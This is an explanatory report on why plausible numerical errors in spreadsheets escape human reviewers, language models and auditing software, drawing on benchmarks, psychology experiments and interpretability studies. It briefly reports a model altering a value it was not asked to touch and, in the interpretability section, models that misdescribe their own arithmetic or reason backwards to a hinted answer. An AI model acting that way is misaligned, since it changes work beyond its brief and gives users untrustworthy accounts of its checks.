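Models also introduced errors. In a workbook where the only problem was inconsistent font colours, Claude Opus 4.6 began a general audit and changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3 instead of changing only its colour. The new value is as plausible as the old one. A company can avoid this risk by asking the model to list suspected errors and having a person make the changes.

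Commercial products did no better. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and two Chinese products on 30 tasks, ten of which involved finding and fixing errors. The best of the four got 15.4% right.

### Why the two spreadsheet tests disagree

Thorne's models found 67% of the errors on average, while the newer models in *SpreadsheetBench 2* repaired at most 12% of the workbooks. Much of the gap comes from the scoring, because Thorne gave credit for each error found. If he had passed only the models that found all 12 errors, one in 20 (5%) would have passed, even though they didn't have to fix anything.

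If a workbook counts as a success only when every error in it is repaired, a model with a moderate success rate on individual errors can get a very low score. Suppose each workbook has three errors and a model has an even chance of repairing each one, independently of the others. It will repair all three in 0.5³ = 12.5% of workbooks.

The spreadsheets were also very different. Thorne's was a small, simple statement with many errors, some of them easy to see. A model that reads it from top to bottom has processed all of it. In a workbook with 21 sheets, the evidence that a formula is wrong may be several sheets away from it.

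Neither test measures what share of the errors in a large workbook a model can list, which is what a reviewer would like to know. For Claude Opus 4.6 that share was probably well above 12%, since it could find an error without repairing it, or repair some errors and miss others.

### Figures that are nearly right

Few tests measure how a model's detection rate changes as the wrong figure gets closer to the right one. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that splits AI-written financial answers into single claims and checks each against source documents. On 50 claims with figures within 5% of the truth, its detection rate fell to 71.4%. Most of the errors it missed were percentages off by at most 0.3 points or amounts off by at most 2%. A reviewer without source documents to check against would probably do worse. Where small errors matter, *FinGround* recommends that people verify every figure.

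Other tests accept roughly correct answers. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) gave ten model set-ups the contents of private equity spreadsheets as text and asked questions such as which company had the highest earnings. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 82.4% of the questions correctly. The average for all ten was 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which covered 152 companies. These averages include GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2024 that got no marks for six of the 24 files because they were too long for it to process.

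The scoring could accept any numerical answer within 5% of the correct value. In the insurance example, the wrong total of 627,000 is 3.2% below the correct 648,000, so it could have counted as correct. Even the 82.4% may therefore include some plausible numerical errors.

### What newer models overlook

There seem to be no published detection rates yet for models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is from *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which tested 20 model set-ups in September 2026 on questions about complete workbooks and data files. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the 70 questions as they would put them to a colleague, usually without saying where to look. The models had Python, a spreadsheet program and up to an hour for each attempt.

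An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing on 38.3% of its attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%. The median was 19.3%. These low scores partly reflect the choice of questions, because each author started from a kind of work in which AI models had already failed them.

Newer models did better than older ones from the same companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 10% of its attempts, 28 points fewer than Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 82% on *FinSheet-Bench* but 7% on the repair tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the test was marked.

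Answering questions involves some of the same work as looking for errors. In 24 of the tasks, the model had to decide which sheet or figure to trust, for instance where a summary total left out a row, as in the insurance example. In 14 tasks, it had to notice that a figure in the question was wrong or that the file lacked the data to answer part of the question.

Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts in detail, and in each one the model had overlooked something in the file. When Muse Spark 1.3 was asked for tenancies with discounts ending or usable break clauses, it correctly listed six but missed three more that qualified only because of break clauses listed on another sheet. GPT-6 Astra gave three of eight codes from a medical data dictionary, and no wrong ones. In a third case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready and stated that the workbook didn't identify who was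 handling a pending certification. Another sheet included that information and showed that only one of the two products was cleared.

Readers would find it hard to fault these answers because almost everything in them is true. A review could fail in the same way. A model might list six real errors, miss three on a sheet it never opened, and leave its user thinking the workbook had only six.

The models had the means to search properly, since a few lines of Python will list every sheet, comment, filter and image in a workbook, as Garre and colleagues point out. Panko's students found more errors when they had to keep reading for a fixed time. A similar rule for models would require them to list every sheet and unique formula first, then record a verdict on each. That would at least show the user which parts the model had not checked. Garre and colleagues suggest that an explicit search step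 would target the failures they examined, but they didn't test one.

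## Why a reader accepts a wrong number that looks right

Some readers accept a wrong number because they skip a check they could have done. The models that Garre and colleagues tested could have listed every sheet in a workbook, but they often missed one that mattered. The finance manager in the insurance example could have added six numbers, but compared the total with last year's costs instead. Other readers can't do the check, for instance because an input has no source to compare it with. Experiments on people, and on the inner workings of small language models, help show how often each is the reason a plausible error gets through.

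### What repeated review leaves behind

Readers accept wrong numbers that look right partly because each round of review mostly removes the errors that are easiest to notice, leaving the harder ones. This effect doesn't depend on how readers think.

Suppose a company's spreadsheets contain 100 large errors and 100 small ones, and each round of review catches 90% of the remaining large errors and 40% of the remaining small ones. After two rounds, 100 × 0.1² = 1 large error and 100 × 0.6² = 36 small ones remain. In general, if each round catches a share d of the remaining errors of some type, the share left after k rounds is (1 − d)^k.

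| | Large errors left | Small errors left | Small errors as a share of those left | Share of those left that the next round would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 100 | 50% | 65% |
| After one round | 10 | 60 | 86% | 47% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 36 | 97% | 41% |

Half of the original errors were large, but someone who saw only the 37 surviving errors might conclude that people rarely make large mistakes. Both reviewers are equally good at catching each type of error, but the second looks worse because it finds 47% of the errors, compared with 65% for the first.

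Reviewers catch a smaller share of small errors than of large ones in each round, so small errors make up a growing share of those that remain. This may be one reason why most of the errors that Powell and colleagues found in working spreadsheets changed the result by less than 10%, though people may also make more small errors to begin with. This selection effect doesn't explain why reviewers miss small errors more often.

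### A calculator that gives wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave undergraduates six maths problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students in their first study, they programmed the calculator to add 15% to the answer on two problems. It gave 1,994 − 1,942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation, or ignored the display and entered the right answer.

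Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21%) showed suspicion, as did 8 of the 109 (7%) who used it for the division. When the researchers invited feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator mentioned doubts about it. Most undergraduates can surely subtract 1,942 from 1,994 on paper, so lack of ability is a poor explanation, at least for the subtraction.

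The researchers then tried bigger errors. In small pilot studies, adding 30%, 60% or 90% didn't make students much more suspicious. Adding 120% did, and in the second study 53 of 87 students (61%) showed suspicion on the subtraction and 16 of 110 (15%) on the division.

Half of the students saw the problems as bare sums and half as short stories, in which the subtraction became a question about a grandmother's age. When the error was 120%, students who read the stories were much more likely to be suspicious than those who saw bare sums. The calculator gave 114, an unremarkable answer to a subtraction but a very strange age for a grandmother. When the error was 15%, the stories made no clear difference, presumably because 60 is as believable an age as 52. When the researchers compared the studies, the larger error had no clear effect on students who saw only bare sums. People seem to have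 become suspicious when the answer clashed with something they knew about the world, which a plausible error by definition doesn't do.

Neither extra time nor the chance of a reward made students much more suspicious. In some versions of the first study, the calculator took four seconds to show each answer, which gave students a chance to estimate it themselves, but they were no more suspicious. In a third study, students who did well could win a $5 gift card. They scored higher on the maths questions than earlier groups, but their suspicion of the 120% errors didn't rise significantly.

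These students had good reason to trust a calculator, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes, so the rates are weak evidence about trained reviewers. They are more relevant to a manager who assumes Excel has done the arithmetic and approves a forecast on that basis.

### Rough size and surface form

People also use shortcuts when their only task is to judge whether a sum is right. In some experiments, participants see a short calculation with an answer and press a key for true or false. In *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties*, participants took 606 milliseconds to reject a wrong answer close to the right one and 583 milliseconds to reject one further away, and they made more mistakes on the close ones. *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems* found that this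 advantage levels off as the gap between the answer shown and the true one grows. People responded 196 milliseconds faster when the gap was medium rather than small, but only 36 milliseconds faster when it was large rather than medium.

People reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, according to research summarised in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*. The product of two even numbers can't be odd, so a reader can rule out 23 without working out that the answer is 24.

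The differences are fractions of a second, and nearly every adult can do the sums. The differences suggest that rough size and surface form help people reject a number before, or alongside, any exact calculation. If a busy reader stops at that point, they will accept numbers that are about the right size and in the right form.

A very large error can also go unnoticed if everything around it is wrong in the same way. Ricketts (1990), in *Powers-of-Ten Information Biases*, studied information in which the figures were consistently too high or too low by a power of ten. People rarely noticed, and they did not do significantly better when the error was larger or when they were told to look for it. One such figure among correct ones would stand out, but these figures were consistent with each other. The people who did notice used better strategies for searching and verifying. So "large" in the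 worked example above means conspicuous, which depends on what the reader has to compare the figure with.

The look of a spreadsheet can also affect how much people trust it, as in an experiment by Reithel and colleagues. *Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016), which studied a tool that runs users' own test rules on a spreadsheet, cites that experiment to help explain overconfidence among its participants. Most of them liked how their spreadsheet looked. Participants without the tool rated the spreadsheet as harder to maintain than those with the tool did, but they were more confident that it was still correct after they had changed it.

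### Knowing the right answer and not using it

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it is useful here because experimenters can check separately whether a person knew enough to spot the mistake.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with 914 people. In the second, 200 people answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer, and every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants still answered more than half of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

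Afterwards the researchers asked participants directly for each correct name, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. When they excluded the questions where a participant didn't know the name, the share of faulty questions that people answered as if nothing were wrong fell only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains almost none of the illusion.

In discussing this result, Speckmann and Unkelbach make the mistake their paper is about. They write that participants might recognise that it was not Noah who took the animals, but be unable to produce the correct name, "Moses". The two names are reversed, and the error remained in the published paper.

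One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only parts of a question with what they remember and accept it when enough of it fits. Moses fits because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure. In an earlier experiment by Erickson and Mattson, which Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise, the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon. The wrong total of 627,000 in the insurance example fits in a similar way, since it is in the right place on the page and close to last year's costs. This is only an analogy, because the experiments used names and facts, not totals. Other research has found that expertise weakens the illusion, which gives some support to expert review.

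Financial incentives only slightly reduced how often students missed errors. In the third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 for students with nothing at stake.

### When people do look

Rewards seem to work better when they are specifically for finding errors. In *Can humans detect errors in data?*, Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997) set out to challenge the view that people are bad at this. Their participants calculated pension benefits from data with planted errors. Some learned that the best 30% would have a chance to win $100, and that finding errors would count three times as much as calculating the pensions correctly (Klein, 2001, *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms*). For others, the prizes depended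 mainly on the pension calculations or were open to everyone regardless of performance. The type of incentive affected the share of errors people found.

Participants also received a memo about the clients who had supplied the data. One version warned that these clients' data tended to contain many errors, and another said it was mostly free of them. Klein reports that the memo did not affect detection. In her follow-up experiment, *Detecting errors in data*, instead of receiving a memo, some participants first worked through another division's data, in which either 30% or 4% of the items were wrong. This changed how many errors they found in the next set. Warning people that errors are common seems to affect detection much less than encountering errors does, which fits the weak effect of Panko's warnings to his students.

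One likely reason a prize helped here but not in the calculator study is that LaCour and colleagues rewarded good performance in general, so their students had no particular reason to doubt the calculator. Klein and colleagues told people they would earn the prize for detecting errors. But the failure of Ricketts's instructions suggests that even a reader who is trying hard needs something to compare the figure with.

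Professionals may do better because looking for errors is part of their job. In *Detection and correction of data errors* (2007), Klein found that consulting actuaries, who calculate pensions for a living, were effective at detecting data errors. Incentives and the importance of the error affected how they looked for errors.

Some readers miss errors because they don't understand what they are reading. In *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021) watched people try to understand spreadsheets that somebody else had built. The participants often couldn't find the information they needed and carried on with guesses, and 12 of the 15 eventually decided to go back to the spreadsheet's author. A reward for finding errors would not have helped them understand what a formula was for.

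### Four small models that could add

Language models can also fail to use arithmetic they can do when they check a solution. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked inside four small models to find out why. Each test item was a short word problem with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say whether the solution was valid. The researchers put errors in the sum, the final answer, or both.

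| Model | Gives the correct sum | Detects an error in the sum only | Detects the same error in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 100% | 90% | 41% |

For the last two columns, a model got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct one, so random guessing would score 25%. Three of the four models scored below that on repeated errors because they tended to call everything valid. They could all work out that 5 + 8 is 13, yet they usually accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The version of Qwen trained for mathematics did best of the four when the equation and the conclusion gave different numbers, and worst when both gave the same wrong number.

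A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers, 28 in three of these models and 32 in Phi-3-Mini. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a faulty solution and on a sound one, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and sees whether the verdict changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation of this method to find the parts of each model responsible for its verdicts. Less than 0.1% of the connections in each model were enough to reproduce its verdicts. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the point where the model processes the final answer.

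Bertolazzi and colleagues found several attention heads that responded to matching digits, which they call consistency heads. One in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B linked the first digit of the sum's result to the first digit of the final answer when the two were the same, and did likewise for the second digits. If the solution gives 16 and then 13, only the first digits match, and the mismatch is a sign of an error. If it gives 16 and then 16, both pairs match, just as they do in a correct solution that gives 13 and then 13.

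The researchers tested whether the consistency heads control the verdict. They gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B a solution with the same error in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions, although the input text hadn't changed. The other three models also improved. Because the researchers also made the substituted patterns more than three times as strong, the experiment is better evidence that these heads can control the verdict than of how much they normally contribute.

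### The sum arrives too late

The models check digits instead of using the correct sum, apparently because the sum isn't ready when they check. Information passes through the layers in order, so layer 12 can't use a result that only becomes available in layer 22. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the connections that do the addition were mainly in layers above the consistency heads.

Linear probes, simple programs trained to predict the correct sum from a model's internal state at a given layer, confirmed the timing. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. They also did fairly well in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, but not of any other model, and Phi-3-Mini was the best at detecting repeated errors. This fits the explanation, but with four models it could be a coincidence, and Phi-3-Mini still got most of these items wrong.

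In a final experiment, the researchers gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B the missing information earlier by adding its internal state from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, to layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone didn't fall much. Similar changes clearly helped Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but were less successful in Llama-3.2-3B.

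The experiment explains a narrow task well. Every problem added two single-digit numbers, and every result, right or wrong, was between 10 and 19. All the errors were therefore believable in size, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have noticed 5 + 8 = 160. All four models have fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), far fewer than the leading models. The method for finding the important connections is also approximate and may have missed some.

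The models also had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. A model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" can read the 13 back as text, starting from the first layer, and compare it with the 16 in the solution. Writing out the sum has much the same effect as the researchers' intervention, without altering the model. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that Qwen3-14B caught far fewer calculation errors with written reasoning switched off. But it missed most of them even with reasoning on, so something else must go wrong when a model reviews a long financial document. It may never attempt the sum, or it may add the wrong figures.

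### How a larger model adds

Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, added 36 and 59. The model ran two sets of steps in parallel. One estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

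When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. A model's report that it added up a column may likewise describe how people usually do it. Such a report is weak evidence that the model did the check, unless a program or a written calculation comes with it.

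Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that, when given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted number. A reviewer always has such a hint, because the figure under review is already on the page. The example involved the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily calculate, so the same thing may not happen when a model checks an ordinary column of costs.

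Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are the successes. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those spirals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an attempt to label the steps of about 200 additions automatically. The labels mostly named digits or vague categories such as "numeric context", and didn't reveal the two parallel paths.

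### How alike people and models are

The students with the faulty calculator and the four small models could do at least some of the sums, but they accepted wrong answers that didn't clash with anything they were comparing them with. By contrast, 114 clashed with what the students knew about grandmothers, and, for the models, 16 clashed with a 13 in the next sentence.

People compared the numbers with what they knew from outside the problem, whereas the consistency heads matched digits within the text. A manager who expected costs of about 628,000 would question a total of 900,000 however many times the report repeated it. There is no sign in the consistency heads' behaviour that they would help a model do the same, but other parts of a larger model might, since GPT-4o was good at spotting wrong units.

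People and models also face different obstacles. A person can decide to use a calculator, and Klein's experiments suggest that rewarding people for finding errors makes them search more effectively. A small model that has to answer in one word can't move its addition to an earlier layer, whatever its instructions. It needs to be able to write the sum down first or have a program do it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths and the way people reject 6 × 4 = 23 both involve rough size and some property of the last digit. But the people in those experiments were judging an answer they were shown, while the model was producing one. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test whether the same two paths are involved when the model checks somebody else's total.

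## Which errors leave a trace that a calculation can find

People notice a wrong figure when it conflicts with something they know, and a calculation can likewise find one only if there is something it conflicts with. If a sum leaves out the last row, adding up the rows again gives a different total. But a forecast that leaves out a cost altogether is still internally consistent, so recalculating it won't reveal the omission. How many errors calculation can catch therefore depends on which of these kinds people make more often.

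The closest thing to a direct test is a group of studies comparing people with software that checks spreadsheets. Their results vary widely. In one study the best program scored 84%, while in another, two programs hardly ever pointed usefully to an error.

### What the software looks for

Most of these programs flag cells that match a list of suspicious patterns, such as a formula that refers to an empty cell. They also draw a map of each sheet, showing which cells hold labels, numbers or formulas, and which formulas are copies of each other. *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) explains that grouping similar formulas makes irregular cells easy to spot. If a row has the same copied formula for eleven months and a typed number for August, the August cell stands out on the map.

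Spreadsheet auditing software doesn't work out what a total should be or compare a salary with the payroll record, so it doesn't perform a computed check in the sense used here. Kulesz and Ostberg (2013) reviewed 14 programs in *Practical Challenges with Spreadsheet Auditing Tools* and note that users don't give them a specification, so the programs rely on their own assumptions about what looks wrong. These assumptions vary. For example, some programs ignore 0 and 1 when looking for typed-in numbers in formulas.

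Aurigemma and Panko compare the software to a spell checker, which catches "theb" typed in place of "then" but not "them", because "them" is also a word. The software misses plausible numerical errors in the same way.

### Tests with planted errors

In *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010), Nixon and O'Hara describe a test first presented in 2001. They adapted a retailer's turnover report and planted 17 errors in it. Seven didn't yet affect any result, and four of those were formulas replaced by typed numbers. The other ten were three wrong sums, five errors of logic and two missing rows.

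Nixon gave each program three points for a clear indication of an error, two for a strong hint, one for a weak hint and none for no hint.

| Program | Clear indication | Strong hint | Weak hint | No hint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpACE | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Spreadsheet Detective | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| Operis Analysis Kit | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 65% |
| Excel Auditor | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 27% |

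The scores are shares of the available points, not detection rates. SpACE, which the UK customs service developed for its tax inspectors, clearly indicated only 9 of the 17 errors (53%). An experienced user from the customs service tested SpACE without knowing where the errors were. Nixon tested the other programs himself and did know, so he had to guess whether a hint would have been enough for somebody who didn't.

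The programs did worst on the missing rows. When a row was missing from every sheet, only SpACE gave even a strong hint. When a row was missing from the report but still in the data, SpACE and Operis indicated it clearly, because they can list cells that no formula uses. An omission can leave a trace if the omitted item is still in the workbook, as the insurance row was in the first cost forecast.

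In a 2004 experiment that Aurigemma and Panko summarise, Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet (Panko elsewhere says 14), ran 11 programs on it and asked 65 people to inspect it. The people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, found 37% of the errors and the programs averaged 27%, but they were good at finding different kinds of error.

| Planted error | People | Programs |
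|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Incorrect range | 57% | 9% |
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |

A number stored as text looks normal on the screen, but Excel leaves it out when it adds up the column. A program can read the cell's type, while a person usually sees only the digits. A mistyped number is still a number, so a program finds nothing wrong with its cell, but a person may know that the value is unlikely. *CheckCell* (2014) says more generally that testing and static analysis, which examines formulas without running them, can find faults in programs "but not in data".

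If one person and one program had worked separately, each at the overall rate Anderson measured across all 15 errors, together they would have found about 54% of the errors.

### Errors that students made themselves

Aurigemma and Panko object that neither experiment's errors were chosen according to how often people make them. Many of the planted errors were the kind the software was designed to find, and few required knowledge of the business. The choice of errors can greatly affect the result. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a language model tested on academic papers found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of reversed statements and typing errors.

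They therefore tested two programs, Excel's own error check and Spreadsheet Professional, on the natural errors in the students' slow-cooker forecasts. Five students ran both programs on 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors. They already knew where the errors were, and only had to record whether a program had flagged each one in a way that might help an inspector. They were to give the program the benefit of the doubt.

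The students had 97 × 5 × 2 = 970 chances to record a useful flag and recorded five, or 0.52%. Readers had found 56% of the same errors.

The 0.52% figure exaggerates the gap because it is a share of the students' judgements rather than of the errors. One student accounted for all five useful flags, and no error got a useful flag from both programs, so by that student's generous standard the software found five of the 97 errors, or about 5%. That is still less than a tenth of the readers' rate.

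Aurigemma and Panko attribute this to planning errors, which made up 84% of the errors. A student who misunderstands how to calculate a cost can still write a tidy formula. The software did slightly better on execution errors, giving useful flags in 1.9% of chances, compared with 0.25% for planning errors. People also did better on execution errors, finding 69% of them.

*Smelling Faults in Spreadsheets*, by Abreu, Cunha and colleagues, seems to contradict this, reporting that their software located more than 70% of the errors in largely the same spreadsheets. But they compared each student's spreadsheet with the correct solution and counted every cell with a wrong value, including cells with correct formulas that depended on a wrong cell. In one spreadsheet they counted ten wrong cells, including the net income for both years.

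Abreu and colleagues' most successful pattern was a formula that refers to many other cells. In an income forecast, such formulas tend to be totals, and one mistake higher up makes several totals wrong. So a program that flags totals will often flag a wrong value without detecting the mistake that caused it. The researchers also picked the best patterns using the same spreadsheets on which they reported the results, so the software might do less well on new spreadsheets.

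### What found the errors in working spreadsheets

The first Dartmouth audit is the best evidence for the software. For each of the 483 errors, Powell and colleagues recorded whether the auditors had found it with the maps, the automated tests or by reading the remaining formulas.

| Type of error | Maps | Automated tests | Reading the remaining formulas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 93 | 62 | 27 | 182 |
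| Reference | 40 | 91 | 28 | 159 |
| Logic | 59 | 24 | 23 | 106 |
| Copy/paste | 11 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Omission | 8 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Data input | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 214 | 183 | 86 | 483 |

Maps account for 44% of the errors, automated tests for 38% and reading for 18%. The totals behind these percentages differ slightly from the published totals of 213 for maps, 180 for the two programs' tests and 88 for reading. The published totals add up to 481 instead of 483, although every row is correct.

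The article has two other slips of this sort. It says the automated tests in Spreadsheet Professional flagged 1,757 of the 4,855 faulty cells and missed 3,089, but the difference is 3,098, so the last two digits are swapped. It also gives the number of formulas in the largest spreadsheet as 63,371 in the text and 63,731 in a table. All three errors are easy to make, produce believable numbers, and don't affect the conclusions. A reader can find the first two with a calculator and the third by comparing the text with the table, but only the original spreadsheet can show which formula count is right.

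The auditors did the reading last, so the 18% for reading covers only errors that the maps and tests had missed and is not a detection rate. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that reading would have found more if it had come first. An auditor also had to inspect each map and decide whether an irregular cell was wrong, so people did part of the work credited to the software.

Spreadsheet Professional's flags were wrong 90% of the time overall, but some kinds were much more informative than others. Of the 316 flags for formulas that referred to blank cells, 285 pointed to reference errors.

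Powell and colleagues had also expected to find errors by changing inputs and watching the results. In a payroll spreadsheet example from Journal of Accountancy, the reviewer adds an hour to one employee's time, predicts how much each total should rise and checks for any that don't change as predicted. In the insurance example, raising the insurance cost by 1,000 would leave the total at 627,000. The method proved relatively ineffective in the audit, partly because the auditors often couldn't tell the inputs and outputs apart from other numbers.

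### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict partly because the researchers tested different methods. Aurigemma and Panko used only the flags, while maps found more errors than any other method in the Dartmouth audit. Maps might have revealed some of the students' execution errors, but they would help less with a wrong idea applied consistently.

The Dartmouth auditors may also have missed errors that software can't find. They averaged a little over three hours per spreadsheet, including the time to record errors. The median spreadsheet had 105 or 193 unique formulas, depending on which program counted them. At the pace of Panko's students, reading that many would take between four and seven hours. The auditors also couldn't question the developers. If they missed many planning errors for that reason, the software's share of the errors found would look too high.

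However, undergraduates doing an exercise may make more planning errors than people experienced in the work. In *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, Schmitz and Jannach (2016) looked for errors made in real use, in spreadsheets from the collapsed energy company Enron. They compared successive versions of the same file to find small formula changes that looked like corrections.

Schmitz and Jannach found 28 errors that affected the figures: 14 mechanical errors, nine logical errors and five omissions. In one spreadsheet, somebody had multiplied 1,500 by cell D4 instead of D10, which made the result too low, according to an email about the correction. In another, a formula left out the price of gas. Half of the errors were slips, far more than the 16% among the students. But they could find only errors that somebody at Enron had noticed and corrected. Planning errors are harder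 to notice, so the real share of slips was probably lower.

*ExceLint* (2019) describes a newer program that detected 62% of errors, a rate similar to that of human readers. However, the test counted only unambiguous formula errors, and it is often impossible to tell from the formula alone whether revenue should grow with inflation.

Aurigemma and Panko propose a fairer test that runs the software and a full team inspection on the same working spreadsheets. None of the studies described here did this. Until one does, the safest conclusion is that software is good at finding broken patterns and poor at finding wrong ideas, and that nobody knows which kind of error is more common in working spreadsheets.

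### Using people and software together

A company could give its reviewers the software to combine the strengths of both. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) asked whether auditors should work with or without a tool, but they didn't measure how many errors the auditors found. They presented PerfectXL, a program developed by a company Hermans had founded, to eight auditors at one Dutch firm and interviewed them. Five liked its maps, but only three liked the feature that marks risky cells, and four were doubtful about it.

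One of the auditors said, "When you see a sheet that is green, then it will be correct." An experiment suggests such trust is a real danger. In *Spreadsheet Debugging*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021) asked 59 people to look for errors in an Enron cost estimate that contained one original error and eight planted ones. Some participants had a program that highlighted suspicious cells, which the researchers had set up to highlight four of the nine errors and miss the rest.

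| Group | Errors found, out of 9 | Correct cells marked as wrong | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 5.60 | 2.40 | 11.3 |
| Program | 4.05 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Program and warnings | 6.26 | 3.15 | 10.9 |

Almost everyone who had the program without warnings found exactly the four highlighted errors and then stopped, very confident that it had helped them find everything. The manual stated that the program might miss some errors, but this apparently had little effect. Another group had to tick a box acknowledging the program's limits before they started, and saw a reminder when they tried to finish. More than half went back to the spreadsheet after the reminder. This group found slightly more errors than people with no program, but the difference was not statistically significant.

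Mukhtar and colleagues chose errors that the program would miss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program is useful in general. It does show that software can cause people to find fewer errors, even when all its flags are correct.

### Five errors in a small forecast

The software in these studies looked for patterns, so the results don't show how well recomputation, cross-footing or tracing would work. An invented example can at least show which errors each method can detect.

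A company forecasts next year's profit in thousands. Revenue this year was 1,000. A market report predicts growth of 5% after inflation, and inflation of 2%, so revenue next year should be 1,000 × 1.05 × 1.02 = 1,071. The correct costs are:

| | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 189 | 214 | 403 |
| Rent | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Equipment lease | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Marketing | 25 | 29 | 54 |
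| Audit | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Insurance | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 332 | 380 | 712 |

Profit is 1,071 − 712 = 359. Now suppose the person building the forecast makes one of these mistakes:

- Short range. All three total formulas stop one row too early and leave out insurance. Costs come to 691.
- Transposed digits. Salaries for the first half go in as 198 instead of 189. Costs come to 721.
- Thousands for millions. The lease gives each half-yearly payment as 0.06 million, and the builder types 0.06 instead of 60. Costs come to 592.
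- Omitted cost. The company needs an audit for the first time, but the builder doesn't know this, so there is no audit row. Costs come to 694.
- Wrong growth concept. The builder treats 5% as the whole increase in revenue and doesn't add inflation. Revenue comes to 1,050.

For the expectation check, a reviewer adds 2% for inflation to this year's costs of 680 and expects about 694. The reviewer also expects revenue of 1,060, based on past growth of 6%. The reviewer then investigates any figure that differs from its expected value by more than 30.

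| Error | Inspection | Expectation check | Cross-footing | Recomputation from the same inputs | Tracing to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short range | Perhaps | No (3 away) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transposed digits | Unlikely | No (27 away) | No | No | Yes |
| Thousands for millions | Probably | Yes (102 away) | No | No | Yes, if the reviewer checks the units |
| Omitted cost | If the reader knows about the audit | No (0 away) | No | No | If the reviewer starts from the documents |
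| Wrong growth concept | If the reader asks what the 5% means | No (10 away) | No | No | If the reviewer reads the definition |

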